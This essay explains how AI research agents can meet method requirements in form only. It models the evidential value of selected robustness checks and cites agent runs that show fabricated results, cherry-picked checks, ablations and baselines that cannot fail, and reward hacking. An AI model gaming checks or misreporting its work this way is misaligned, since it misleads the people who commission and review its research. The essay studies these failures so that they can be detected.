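# How AI research agents can satisfy method checklists in form only, and what can be done about it

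## What does it mean to meet a method requirement in form only?

Compliance in form only means satisfying the wording of a method requirement without doing the testing it is meant to ensure. AI systems can now carry out a study from the first idea to the written report. The people who commission these studies or train the systems often ask them to repeat the analysis under other settings, remove parts of a new method to see which ones matter, and review the work before handing it in. Each of these steps can expose a false claim. But a system can appear to have followed them while skipping the testing, even if every sentence in the report is true.

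### One passage, two studies

Take an invented case. An AI agent has the job of finding a better way to train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The agent comes up with a trick. After each pass through the training pictures, the classifier gets a second round of practice on the tenth of them that it handled worst. Ordinary training brings the classifier to 81.0% accuracy on pictures it has not seen before, and the trick brings it to 82.2%. The agent concludes that extra practice on hard pictures helps. Its instructions demand robustness checks, an ablation (taking out one part of the method to see what that part contributed) and a self-review, so its report includes this passage:

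> The gain persists on a second dataset, with a larger model and at a lower learning rate. Accuracy falls to 81.1% without the selection of hard pictures. A final review found no remaining errors.

(The learning rate sets how large a correction the classifier makes at each step of training.)

In the honest version of the study, the agent wrote down three robustness checks before the first training run and decided that a gain of at least half a percentage point would count as a pass. It ran only those three checks, and all of them passed. For the ablation, it kept the extra training but drew the pictures at random, to test whether the gain came from the hard pictures or simply from more training. Accuracy fell to 81.1%, so more training on its own explained almost none of the gain. For the review, the agent searched the training data for copies of test pictures, found a few dozen and deleted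 them. It then ran everything again and reported the corrected figures.

In the version that complies in form only, the agent tried five other datasets, four other model sizes and three other learning rates. Only one dataset, one larger model and one lower learning rate showed a meaningful gain, and the agent reported those three and left out the other nine. For the ablation, the agent switched off the extra practice entirely. That left ordinary training, so accuracy had to be close to 81.0%, whatever the source of the gain. For the review, the agent reread its own draft and found only two typos, which it corrected.

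Every sentence of the passage is true of both studies. A reader who has only the report cannot tell them apart, and neither can a judge who ticks off each requirement that has a matching sentence.

### What a research agent controls

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system, driven by a large language model, that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This definition includes programs that only propose ideas. Method requirements work less well for a narrower group of agents that plan a study, write and run the code, analyse the results and write the report with little human help.

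Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied agents of this narrower kind on 100 tasks, most of them built from recent scientific papers. Each agent was told where the science stood and what remained unresolved, but was given neither a method nor the published answer. It then worked alone through six stages: planning, searching the literature, running experiments, analysing them, writing up and reviewing its own report. An average run took about 92 steps. In this setup, the same agent chooses the checks, writes the code for them, sees the results, decides which checks to report and reviews the report, so it could try twelve variations without anyone else knowing.

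Research agents already do a fair amount of real work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026, agents at the company completed on their own 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

### Requirements, and what each one rules out

A method requirement is a demand on how researchers conduct a study, such as "test robustness" or "include an ablation". A method checklist is a list of these requirements. Judges can turn a requirement into a score. A process criterion scores how the work was done, while an outcome metric, such as the 82.2% accuracy, scores the result. The judge is often a language model working from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

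The case for process criteria starts from a weakness of outcome metrics. Fei and colleagues point out that nearly all existing tests of research agents score the endpoint, and they argue that this invites reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it stands for. For example, an agent can let test data leak into the training data or fit its output to the grader's quirks. For the 70 of their 100 tasks that have no numerical target, Fei and colleagues judge the rigour and self-consistency of the agent's process.

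Scores for process are also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. The law goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. If an agent knows about a checklist, the incentive to score well may be enough to draw its effort towards meeting the requirements in form only.

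To see what form without substance leaves out, it helps to go through the common requirements and ask what mistake each one guards against.

The baseline is the method that a new method has to beat, which in the example is ordinary training. A fair baseline ensures that the new method doesn't look good only because it was compared with a weak one. If the agent had tried twenty learning rates for its trick and only one for ordinary training, the tuning could explain some or all of the 1.2-point gain. Ding and colleagues list a weak baseline first among the reasons a machine-written manuscript may contain no discovery, and they also list a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

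Every accuracy figure comes from a specification, a complete set of analytic choices about which data, model and settings to use and which runs to exclude. Usually many specifications are defensible. Three datasets, two model sizes and four learning rates already make 24. A robustness check repeats the analysis under a different defensible choice to see whether the finding holds. It guards against findings that depend on one arbitrary choice and would disappear under a different one.

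An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see how much it contributes, which guards against crediting the wrong one. The trick in the example has two components, the selection of hard pictures and the additional training that comes with it. To separate their effects, an ablation has to remove the selection and keep the additional training. If the agent removes both at once, it can put the result in a table headed "ablation", but it has only repeated its earlier comparison with the baseline.

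Preregistration means fixing hypotheses and analyses in a dated record before seeing the results. It guards against choosing an analysis because of how it came out. The honest agent did a simple version of this when it wrote down its three checks in advance. But preregistration does not protect against a badly built check. An agent can preregister the ablation that switches everything off, run it as planned and learn nothing from it.

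Finally, a self-review is meant to catch errors that earlier steps missed, and its value depends on what the agent checks. Rereading a draft can catch typos, but it will rarely reveal that the training data contains copies of test images.

### What a pass is worth

All of these practices yield evidence in the same way, and the likelihood ratio measures how much evidence each check provides. It is how often the check would pass if the claim were true, divided by how often it would pass if the claim were false.

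Suppose the second dataset shows a gain with probability 0.9 if practice on hard pictures really helps, and with probability 0.1 if the original gain was a fluke. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 9. A reader who thought the claim as likely true as false should now put it at about 90%. If the check passes as often for false claims as for true ones, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence, however much computing time the check took. How much a pass supports the claim therefore depends heavily on how likely the check was to fail if the claim were wrong.

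In practice nobody knows these two rates exactly. A claim can also be false in more than one way. The gain may have been a fluke of the first dataset, or it may be real but any extra training would have produced it. In the second case the gain will probably turn up on another dataset too, so a check with a ratio of 9 against the fluke is nearly worthless against the rival explanation. This is a good reason for a checklist to require an ablation as well as robustness checks, since the two address different errors. A reader can learn little from a count of passes without knowing which errors the checks could have exposed.

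The pass rates must also cover the whole process that led to a check appearing in the report. For example, a report may include a favourable sentence about a second dataset. The rates of 0.9 for true claims and 0.1 for false ones apply to that sentence if the agent ran only one such dataset and would have reported the result either way. They no longer apply if the agent had five datasets to choose from and would have mentioned whichever gave a favourable result. False claims would then get a favourable sentence more than one time in ten, while the rate for true claims, already nine in ten, could rise only a little. The ratio of the true-claim rate to the false-claim rate therefore falls, by an amount that depends on the number of tries.

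### Four histories behind one sentence

A favourable sentence about a check can have at least four histories, and on the page they look much the same.

Fabrication means that the check never ran. The agent writes that the gain persists on a second dataset, and there was no second dataset. Fei and colleagues describe failures of this type, in which an agent reports a result that its own code does not produce, or a method that its logs show it never ran. Such failures leave no trace in the report itself. One has to go to the run record, meaning everything the agent leaves behind in a run: actions, code, logs, data and drafts. Their own validation gives some idea of how much this matters. On 50 runs that human experts had labelled, a language model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5% of the failure patterns that the experts had marked. An agent that could open the code,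 logs and data found 80.7%. (That agent also worked under a more demanding rubric, so access to the files may not account for the whole difference.)

Selection means that the agent ran the check as one of many and left the others out of its report. In the example, three of twelve checks passed, and the harm comes from leaving out the other nine. Trying many specifications is not itself a fault, and reporting all twelve results helps readers. A borderline case is dropping a run because the training crashed, which is reasonable provided that the agent would also have dropped a run with a favourable result for the same reason.

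A check is empty if it was run and accurately reported but could not have failed. The ablation that switches off all extra practice is empty because, given the gain over the baseline, accuracy had to drop whether the hard pictures or just the additional training caused that gain. The drop was equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

Honest weak work is a check that could have failed, though not easily, reported in enough detail for a reader to give it less weight. For example, the agent may have been able to test on only one small extra dataset, and its report states how small. The ratio is then a little above 1. A judge who ticks boxes will unfairly give this work the same tick as the others, while a judge who treats every weak check as deceit will wrongly condemn it.

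The four differ in what happened during the run and what the report discloses, not in the agent's motive. An agent may build an empty ablation because it has worked out that an empty one will satisfy the requirement, or because it does not understand what an ablation is for. The pass is uninformative in both cases, although the remedy may well differ.

Selection and emptiness are the core of the subject because every sentence in a report that relies on them can be true. Fabrication involves false statements, which a reviewer has a good chance of finding by comparing the report with the logs line by line. Selected and empty checks both pass this comparison. If the selected check is a run on a second dataset, for example, the log does contain that run with the reported gain. A reviewer has to count the runs that the report leaves out to expose selection, and has to read the check's code and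 work out what it would have shown if the claim were false to expose emptiness.

Outsiders can more easily read an agent's code than count its runs. Among 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) or the execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and includes a few systems from neighbouring fields. Outsiders could probably detect selective reporting of runs in fewer than 38% of cases, because seeds let them repeat a reported run but don't show how many others the agent discarded.

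## What is a robustness check worth when its author chose it to pass?

A robustness check is weaker evidence when an agent picked it from a larger pool because it passed, and a small model shows how much weaker. Suppose a claim has twenty possible robustness checks, each of which passes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Once we fix whether the claim is true, the result of one check doesn't change the probability of passing another. The agent reports four checks, all of which passed.

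### How selection takes a ratio of 81 down to 1.12

Suppose the agent drew four checks at random, ran only those, and would have reported them whatever the results. If the claim is true, all four pass with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656. If it is false, all four pass with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. The likelihood ratio is 0.656/0.0081, or 81. After seeing all four pass, a reader who started from even odds should put the odds that the claim is true at 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

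Now suppose the agent ran all twenty checks and reported four that passed. It can write the same report whenever at least four of the twenty pass, so the reader needs the probability of that event. When each of n independent checks passes with probability p, the chance that at least k of them pass is

P(at least k of n pass) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j checks out of n. For a true claim (p = 0.9), around eighteen checks pass and the formula gives almost exactly 1. For a false claim (p = 0.3), around six pass, which is already more than the agent needs. The chances of zero, one, two or three passes add up to only 0.107, so the agent gets its four with probability 0.893. The ratio is therefore about 1.12, and a reader who started from even odds ends at 52.8%.

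The table below keeps the report fixed at four passes and varies how many checks the agent ran to get them.

| Checks run | Chance of at least four passes if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.008 | 81 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.031 | 30 | 96.8% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.194 | 5.1 | 83.7% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 2.9 | 74.1% |
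| 20 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 1.12 | 52.8% |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 50.0% |

One spare check already cuts the ratio by nearly two thirds. In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres proves the general result for a journal editor who asks for a fixed number of favourable tests. When the researcher can run enough tests, true and false claims are both almost certain to meet the requirement, so an editor who allows for this learns almost nothing about whether a claim is true from seeing the requirement met.

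All twenty results together are strong evidence, but only the agent sees them. Each pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3 (0.9 over 0.3), and each failure divides them by 7 (0.7 over 0.1). Thirteen or more passes favour the claim, and a false claim passes that many checks in only about one study in 800. If only six checks passed, a reader who saw every result would put the odds at roughly a billion to one against the claim, while a report showing four chosen passes would move the same reader slightly towards believing it.

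Requiring more passes does help, provided that the number required rises with the number of checks the agent can run. Sekeres shows that selected passes become strong evidence again if the required share of passes lies between the two pass rates, here 30% and 90%. To give at least as much evidence as four passes on randomly chosen checks, an agent that can run 20 checks would have to show 12 passes, and one that can run 200 would have to show 76.

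Usually, though, the reader doesn't know how many checks the agent ran, and even mild suspicion makes the passes much weaker evidence. Suppose the reader sees a 90% chance that the agent drew four checks at random and a 10% chance that it picked four passing checks from twenty. The ratio for four passes then falls from 81 to about 7. Honest agents' results are discounted too, because their reports look the same.

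### When checks pass and fail together

Assuming that the checks are independent is generous, because real checks share a dataset, a body of code and most of their settings, and so tend to agree. This correlation weakens the evidence from honestly chosen checks, but it also leaves the agent less room to select checks that pass. If all twenty checks were copies of one another, four passes would be worth exactly as much as one, a ratio of 3, whether the agent drew the checks at random or picked them.

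In a less extreme case, correlation weakens the evidence from randomly chosen checks by more than two thirds but barely hinders an agent that selects which checks to report. Suppose the twenty checks form five families of four, and members of a family always agree. Four random draws often include checks from the same family, so the ratio for four random passes drops from 81 to about 23. An agent that runs all twenty needs only one family to pass. For a false claim, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, which gives a ratio of 1.2.

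Sekeres expects his results to hold if one counts effectively independent tests instead of raw ones, but adds that this would require knowing how strongly the tests are correlated, which in practice is about as demanding as assuming independence. There is also no standard procedure for deciding how much a set of checks is worth. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how far the quantities estimated in the checks lie from the one in the main analysis, allowing for sampling error and for correlation across regressions. This helps in interpreting a table of checks, but it presumably can't correct for checks left out of the table.

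Checks on the same data share its chance errors, however different the analyses are. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reanalysed published studies and found a median effect size that was 99% of the original. By contrast, *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* puts published significant estimates at about three times the size of the results in replication exercises. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different collections of studies, but we would expect such a gap if reanalyses keep the chance errors of the original sample and replications on new data do not. Even if an agent reports all of its specifications and they all agree, the finding might still be a fluke of one dataset.

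### What cheap computation changes

The checks in the model were lenient, since false claims passed 30% of the time. With stricter checks, an author has to try more specifications to get enough passes. Suppose a false claim passes each independent check only 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A person who tries ten specifications will get at least four passes about once in a thousand studies. An agent that tries 200 will get them 99% of the time. Four reported passes from the agent would therefore be nearly worthless as evidence, though the same table from the person would be impressive.

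The old norm of showing a handful of checks worked partly because each check took time, so readers could guess that a researcher had run only a few analyses without being told. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes how coding agents have changed this by making specification search fast and easy and widening the researcher's hidden freedom to choose among analyses.

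Easy iteration is harmful only in some settings. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts empirical research with software, where each new version of a program has to run and pass many strong tests, so more attempts usually mean progress. In much of science, the real test is a discriminating experiment or an independent replication. Analysing the existing data faster provides neither, but it can produce many plausible positive findings.

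The size of the problem also depends on how much computing each check takes. An agent can fit 200 regressions to a survey in very little time. If every check means training a large model from scratch, the computing bill will limit the search, perhaps to the dozen variations in the classifier example. The problem is worst in research where the data already exist and the analysis takes little computing, as in much of economics.

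### Fifty checks or seven thousand

Economics papers commonly show about 50 robustness checks. In their working paper "Editorial Screening When Science Is Cheap", Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argue that papers would need about 7,000 to keep false findings as rare as they were before AI made checks so easy to run. Hullman (2026) reports their argument in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*.

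dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a blog post on the working paper, sets out how the model runs. A journal first commits to a rule that turns the reported evidence into a chance of acceptance. A researcher then has a finding that is null, moderate or extreme, and she doesn't know which. She runs tests one after another at a fixed cost per test, and the results are correlated. At some point another test is no longer worth its cost, so she stops and reports whichever results give the best chance of acceptance. The journal can't verify what she left out.

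Fishman and Sekeres compare two ways a journal could respond when tests become easier to run. It could demand a lower p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no effect, but this mostly makes the researcher search longer. Or it could demand more passed tests. According to dyb's summary, this works if the number required grows in proportion to the number of tests the researcher can run. If it grows more slowly, the journal gradually loses its ability to tell good papers from those with no real effect behind them, however diligent the researcher was in private.

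The figure of 7,000 comes from fitting this model to data. Fishman and Sekeres had an AI coding agent rerun the analyses of around 100 economics papers under thousands of specifications. Their baseline was 50 regressions, the median number that authors reported, and they aimed for a false discovery rate (the share of accepted findings that are false) of 5%. To estimate how much faster agents are, they compared 14 minutes of agent time with 40 hours for the fastest human reanalysis in a set of 41 papers, a ratio of about 172. With these inputs, the model requires 6,994 checks.

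The ratio of 172 rests on a single timing. dyb also gives a more conservative ratio of 103, which would lower the requirement to about 4,200 if it scales in proportion. But the average human reanalysis took 13 days, so the ratio could also be far larger than 172. Timing a whole reanalysis may also be the wrong comparison, because once an economist has working code, adding one more specification to fifty takes little extra time, with or without an agent. The agent saves the most time on writing variations that differ in substance.

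Fishman and Sekeres's treatment of correlation is weaker. They put each paper's specifications in a sequence and model each result as depending on the one before it. They estimate that dependence at about 0.15, so that 100 checks count as roughly 85 independent ones. The estimate is reassuringly stable under several other orderings, but correlation between neighbours is a poor way to detect a flaw that all the specifications share, such as a badly measured variable.

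The model's definition of a false finding is also questionable. It sorts papers by their t-statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error, where values beyond 1.96 count as significant). The null group makes up 62% of papers and centres on 1.6, and the moderate group centres on 3.9. Under the model's assumed spread, about 36% of specifications from the null group are significant, compared with about 97% from the moderate group. These rates are close to the 0.3 and 0.9 used above, so the simple example is plausible. But if there were truly no effect and no bias, only 5% of specifications would be significant. The "null" papers must therefore contain something else, perhaps small real effects, biased data or samples published because they were lucky. The model also counts every extreme result as true, although an artefact can produce a huge t-statistic too.

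The data come from one field, where nearly all the work is observational, and from papers with public replication files. The direction of the result looks solid to me only in the sense that any model with hidden search would produce it, and the specific number deserves little trust. According to dyb, Fishman and Sekeres present the result as a sign that counting checks is the wrong approach. They want journals to audit a set of specifications that the researcher fixed in advance.

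Someone would also have to read the seven thousand checks. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who uses the scope of a submission to separate strong researchers from weak ones. As drafting gets easier, weak researchers can produce any given scope with less effort. Strong researchers can still stand out by taking on more, but reviewers then have to spend time on the additional material. Raising the requirement therefore shifts part of the burden from the author to the reviewer.

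Sekeres points out that both his own analysis and the earlier paper take the hypothesis as given, whereas a researcher can also search over hypotheses. No number of checks can close this gap. If a journal sees all twenty checks and accepts any claim that passes at least thirteen, a false claim gets through about 0.13% of the time. An agent that tries 100 unrelated false claims then has a 12% chance of finding one that passes, and with 1,000 claims the chance is 72%. It can then report all twenty checks for that claim.

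### Who composes the multiverse?

One natural response to selective reporting is a multiverse analysis, which lists every defensible option for each analytic choice, runs all the combinations and reports every result. Readers can then see whether a finding holds throughout and, if not, which choices it depends on. Because agents can easily run this many analyses, several recent proposals would make multiverse analysis the standard way to present results.

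The weak point is that somebody has to decide which specifications count as "defensible". Suppose the agent from the classifier example tests its trick on two datasets, with two model sizes and three learning rates, for a total of twelve specifications. The gain appears in all six on the first dataset and in none on the second, so 50% support the claim.

The agent adds three variants of the first dataset: one without the blurriest 1% of pictures, one with slightly different cropping and one with another method of resizing. A careful researcher might make any of these choices. The multiverse now has thirty specifications, and the gain appears in 24 of them, or 80%. A critic could add three variants of the second dataset instead and report a gain in 20%. Nobody has hidden a run or misreported a number, and all three versions rest on the same finding, that the trick works on one dataset and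 fails on the other.

Leaving options out is even simpler. If the agent never includes the second dataset, every specification agrees, and a reader would have to notice that the dataset is missing.

This is why methodologists warn against reading the share of agreeing specifications as the probability that a claim is true. Hullman explains that the paths in a multiverse are not random draws from a well-defined population, so their frequencies don't have that meaning. She also notes that experts in the same field regularly disagree about which specifications to include. On this view, a multiverse is most useful for criticism, because it shows which choices affect the result. In the example, it would show that the choice of dataset does, whatever percentage of specifications agree.

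Some methodologists give more weight to consistency across analyses. Hullman quotes Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), who hold that the more results vary, the more uncertain the answer is and the less credible any single finding becomes. That seems right when different people chose the analyses in good faith and all the analyses address the same question, but it is much less convincing when whoever makes the claim also chose the analyses.

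Sekeres gives three requirements for a usable set. The researcher must choose it before seeing the results, or by a procedure that others can audit. It must be broad enough to include the choices that a sceptical but reasonable reader would raise. It must also be narrow enough that every member tests the same claim, since otherwise a failure may not count against the claim and a pass may not support it. Broadening the set makes this last requirement harder to meet, and there is no formula for how broad the set should be.

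Published robustness rates have the same problem. In economics and political science, Brodeur and colleagues found that 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, with the same sign, under their checks. In medicine, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) used AI agents to reproduce 579 findings and try alternative analyses, and flagged major effects for only 55 of them (9.5%). The paper describes this as an encouraging sign for medical research, and it may be. But the two projects defined failure differently and selected alternative analyses in different ways, so the gap between their results may partly reflect who chose the analyses.

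### Selection that nobody intended

Selection can happen even when the agent runs only one check. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this a "garden of forking paths". A researcher looks at the data and makes a series of reasonable choices that lead to a single analysis. With different data, she would have made different but equally reasonable choices and run a different analysis.

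Suppose the trick for training image classifiers has no effect. The agent breaks the results down into ten kinds of picture and notices that accuracy on animals has gone up. It reasons that many animals look alike, so extra practice on hard pictures should help most there. It runs one significance test, on the animal pictures, and the test passes. If vehicles had done best by chance, the agent would have found a reason for vehicles instead. If each kind of picture has an independent 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, and the agent always tests the most promising one, it will get a significant result about 40% of the time.

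People do this in good faith. *Drowning in junk science* (2025) attributes much bad research to well-meaning people who start with a vague idea, run a study and then find some p-values to support it. Dr Kattan, a co-author of Brodeur and colleagues' study, says in Georgetown University in Qatar's *The star problem* that trying analyses until one is significant is rarely malicious fraud. Some of the choices involved are legitimate and even necessary, but the desire for a significant result can shape those choices when such results are rewarded.

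As with empty checks, intent doesn't change what a pass is worth, but it does affect how a reviewer can detect the problem. An agent that runs twelve checks and reports three leaves the other nine in its logs, and an instruction to report every run would reveal them. The agent that followed the animal pictures ran one test and reported it, so the same instruction would reveal nothing new. A reviewer would have to ask what it would have tested if the data had come out differently, or require it to name the group before it sees any results.

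## How can an ablation or test be built so that it cannot fail?

A test cannot fail if it would support the claim whether or not the claim is true. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo builds her account of evidence in *Severe Testing* (2025) on ruling out such tests. Under her severity requirement, the hypothesis must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would have agreed less well if it were false. A reader can usually tell from a report whether the first condition holds, but the second depends on results the test could have produced but didn't.

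In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo uses "severity" to mean how thoroughly someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. She takes the word from Karl Popper, who held that a claim earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it. She adds that sincerely looking for flaws is not enough, because the method must also be able to find them. She calls the opposite of a severe test "bad evidence, no test".

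Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios, at least when researchers compute them only from the data in hand, because such a ratio stays the same however the researcher arrived at the hypothesis or the test. A ratio of pass rates that already allows for selection avoids this problem. It still compares the claim with only one rival, though, which is her other worry and which the example of the second dataset illustrated. In an example she borrows from her opponents, one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" is infinite. But the same swan could easily have turned up if only 30% were white.

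There are at least six ways to build a check that does not meet the severity requirement. Fei and colleagues found examples of four in the files of actual runs. They picked these cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases show that agents do such things but don't show how often they do them.

### A threshold out of reach

Fei and colleagues told their agents to state what result would show their hypothesis to be wrong, and not to treat a hypothesis as ready if no result could. One agent hypothesised that research combining artificial intelligence, connected devices that run AI, and digital twins (computer models that mirror physical systems) was an emerging frontier and not yet an established field. It would give up the hypothesis if more than 50% of papers already integrated all three topics and those papers had a stable, mature core.

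The agent found that about 0.67% of the papers in its collection qualified. To count against the hypothesis, the share would have had to reach 50%, about 75 times higher, and the mature core would have had to be present too. A low share was almost inevitable because a paper counted only if its text contained all four narrow search terms. Even an established field would probably have fallen far short of 50%.

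The agent formally followed the instructions by naming a specific number that would have refuted its claim, and a judge can confirm this without knowing the field. To notice that the result was never going to be that number, the judge needs a rough idea of what share an established field would reach.

The agent could have found that out by running the same kind of search on several combinations of topics that everyone regards as established fields. It could then have set its threshold at the lowest share it found. If that share had been 0.5%, the hypothesis would have failed.

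A reachable threshold still doesn't guarantee a severe test. Another agent working on the same question compared the number of papers that mentioned all three topics with the number expected if the topics occurred independently. It found 29 papers where chance predicted about 51, and concluded that researchers had studied the three topics largely in isolation. Fei and colleagues object that narrow terms nearly always co-occur less than chance predicts, because papers cluster by subfield. The strength of this effect surely depends on how the collection is assembled, but the agent didn't rule the effect out, so its test could have failed but perhaps rarely would have.

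### Shaking numbers that the agent typed in

A bootstrap is a standard way to measure how much a result depends on the particular sample. The researcher draws new samples at random from the original data, repeats the estimate on each and checks how much the estimates vary. If a finding rests on a few unusual cases, many of the new samples will leave them out, and the finding will be weaker in those samples.

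One of Fei and colleagues' agents reported a "bootstrap" that involved no sample. It had built a model of why small and medium-sized firms adopt digital technology, and found that removing the skills barrier would raise adoption most, by 3.71 percentage points. But the agent had set each barrier's weight by hand, based on assumptions from the literature, and the ranking followed from those weights. For its bootstrap, it shifted the weights at random by up to 40% and reran the model, and skills came first in 68% of the runs.

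This check does not test the claim, as a small example shows. Suppose the agent gives two barriers, skills and cost, weights of 1.0 and 0.7. If it shifts each weight up or down by up to 40%, with every shift equally likely, skills will come first about 84% of the time. If the agent had swapped the weights, cost would have come first about 84% of the time. Neither figure depends on any fact about firms. The check can fail only when the typed weights are close together, which also has nothing to do with what holds real firms back.

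Shifting the weights is reasonable if the report presents it as a test of how much the ranking depends on their exact values. But calling it a bootstrap leads readers to expect a test against data. For a real bootstrap, the agent would have needed a survey of firms, from which it could estimate the weights and then resample the firms. Without one, it could have varied each weight over the whole range that published studies allow. If the ranking had stayed the same, it would at least have been based on those studies.

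### A rival without the key information

A comparison with a baseline also cannot fail if the baseline lacks what it needs to perform well. One agent compared two models for an hourly forecast that drew on weather and the time of day: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. LightGBM had an average error of 5.95% and the LSTM 48.79%. The agent reported that LightGBM was 8.2 times better and concluded that deep sequence models were unnecessary.

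The agent's code explains the gap. The tree model received the target's values from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier, along with rolling averages. According to a comment in the code, only the tree model received these inputs. The neural network therefore had no past values of the target to learn from, although learning from past values is its strength. The agent's own analysis then found that the target's value one hour earlier was the most important predictor.

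This comparison looks exemplary in a results table because it uses a respected baseline, the same test data and the same error measure. But the tree model could have lost only if both models had received the same inputs. The agent should also have included a "persistence" forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If that forecast had also reached an error of 6%, the tree model would have added almost nothing.

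A persistence forecast also guards against a broken baseline. In another forecasting run, the agent's preferred model beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data. The agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical.

Measurements of computing speed have the same problem. In one example from *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of how to measure AI agents that speed up software, the best version of a small program ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. *AutoTuneBench* also cites a public case in which a speedup claimed by Sakana, an AI company, fell from 3.13x to 1.49x under a fairer comparison, although the code had not changed. The *AutoTuneBench* system automatically sets aside any speedup above 10x, which catches extreme cases but would miss a modest advantage from a weak baseline.

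### A simulation that contains its own conclusion

Agents often lack suitable data for the questions they work on, so they simulate some. One agent studied whether farmers' cooperatives include more farmers than private buyers do. It simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons, repeated the simulation with 60 random seeds, used real cost figures from Punjab and ran standard statistical tests. In the simulation, cooperatives included more farmers.

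The agent had built this result into the simulation by setting payment reliability at 0.9 for cooperatives and 0.72 for private buyers, and contract stability at 0.75 and 0.35. Its statistical tests could show only that the resulting gap exceeded the simulation's random noise. Adding seeds shrinks that noise, so with enough seeds almost any gap built into the parameters would have become significant. In its own review, the agent admitted that its assumptions produced the gap mechanically and that it had not shown that real cooperatives and private buyers differ.

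Simulations like this can still be useful. The agent could have given both kinds of buyer equal starting values and measured how large a difference in payment reliability is needed to produce a noticeable gap. The claim would then fail if payment records showed that the real difference is smaller.

Fitting can also build the conclusion into a test. One agent adjusted six parameters in its model until the model matched the published decomposition temperatures of four related compounds. It then reported the match, which was within about 0.1 degrees, as evidence of a mechanism. Such a close match is unsurprising when there are more parameters than temperatures. Fitting a simpler model to three of the compounds and using it to predict the fourth compound's temperature would have been a test that could fail.

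A control experiment can be uninformative for a similar reason. In a chemistry run, an agent calculated an energy difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole between two mirror-image forms, and exactly 0.0 in a control. But in the control, its sampling method generated the same 231 arrangements for both forms, so the difference had to be zero whatever the chemistry. Individual energies varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole, and one random seed reversed the sign of the effect. Sampling the two forms independently in the control would have shown how large a difference noise alone can produce, which readers needed to know to judge the 2.0 result.

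### Removing a part from a tuned system

Reviewers give ablations a lot of weight. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, calls a clean ablation one of the strongest signs of credibility in an evaluation. In the basic design, "leave one out", researchers remove one component and treat the resulting drop in performance as that component's contribution.

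The results usually look like those in *YouRA* (2026), which describes a system for research agents. Removing any one of four components while leaving the rest of the workflow in place lowered the overall score across 30 matched comparisons, and all four drops stayed significant after a correction for multiple testing. This is good evidence that the finished system relies on each component, but weaker evidence that a system designed and adjusted to work without that component would perform worse.

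The reason is that developers tune the parts of a system to work together. Take a training method with a component that doubles the size of every correction and does nothing else. Let *r* be the learning rate and *e* the effective size of the corrections, so that *e* = 2*r* with the component and *e* = *r* without it. Suppose that accuracy depends only on *e*:

accuracy = 82 − 8(*e* − 1)²

An ablation can make a useless component look helpful if the agent tunes the learning rate only for the full system. Consider a hypothetical component that does nothing except double the effective learning rate. The agent tunes the full system and finds that a learning rate of 0.5 works best, giving an accuracy of 82%. It then removes the component without retuning, so the effective rate falls from 1 to 0.5 and accuracy falls to 80%. The ablation table credits the component with two points, but raising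 the learning rate to 1 would have restored accuracy to 82% without it. If the agent had tuned the plain system first and then added the component without retuning, the effective rate would have risen to 2, accuracy would have dropped to 74%, and the component would have looked harmful.

In general, the drop in an ablation without retuning has two parts:

measured drop = real contribution + what retuning would recover

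Retuning after removing a component can't lower the score, because one can always keep the old settings, though chance can slightly upset this on fresh test data. An ablation without retuning therefore tends to overstate the component's contribution, and a useless component will look either neutral or necessary. Even a harmful component can look necessary. If it lowers the score by half a point and retuning would recover two points, the ablation shows a benefit of 1.5 points. The ablation can show that a component is harmful only if the harm is greater than what retuning would recover.

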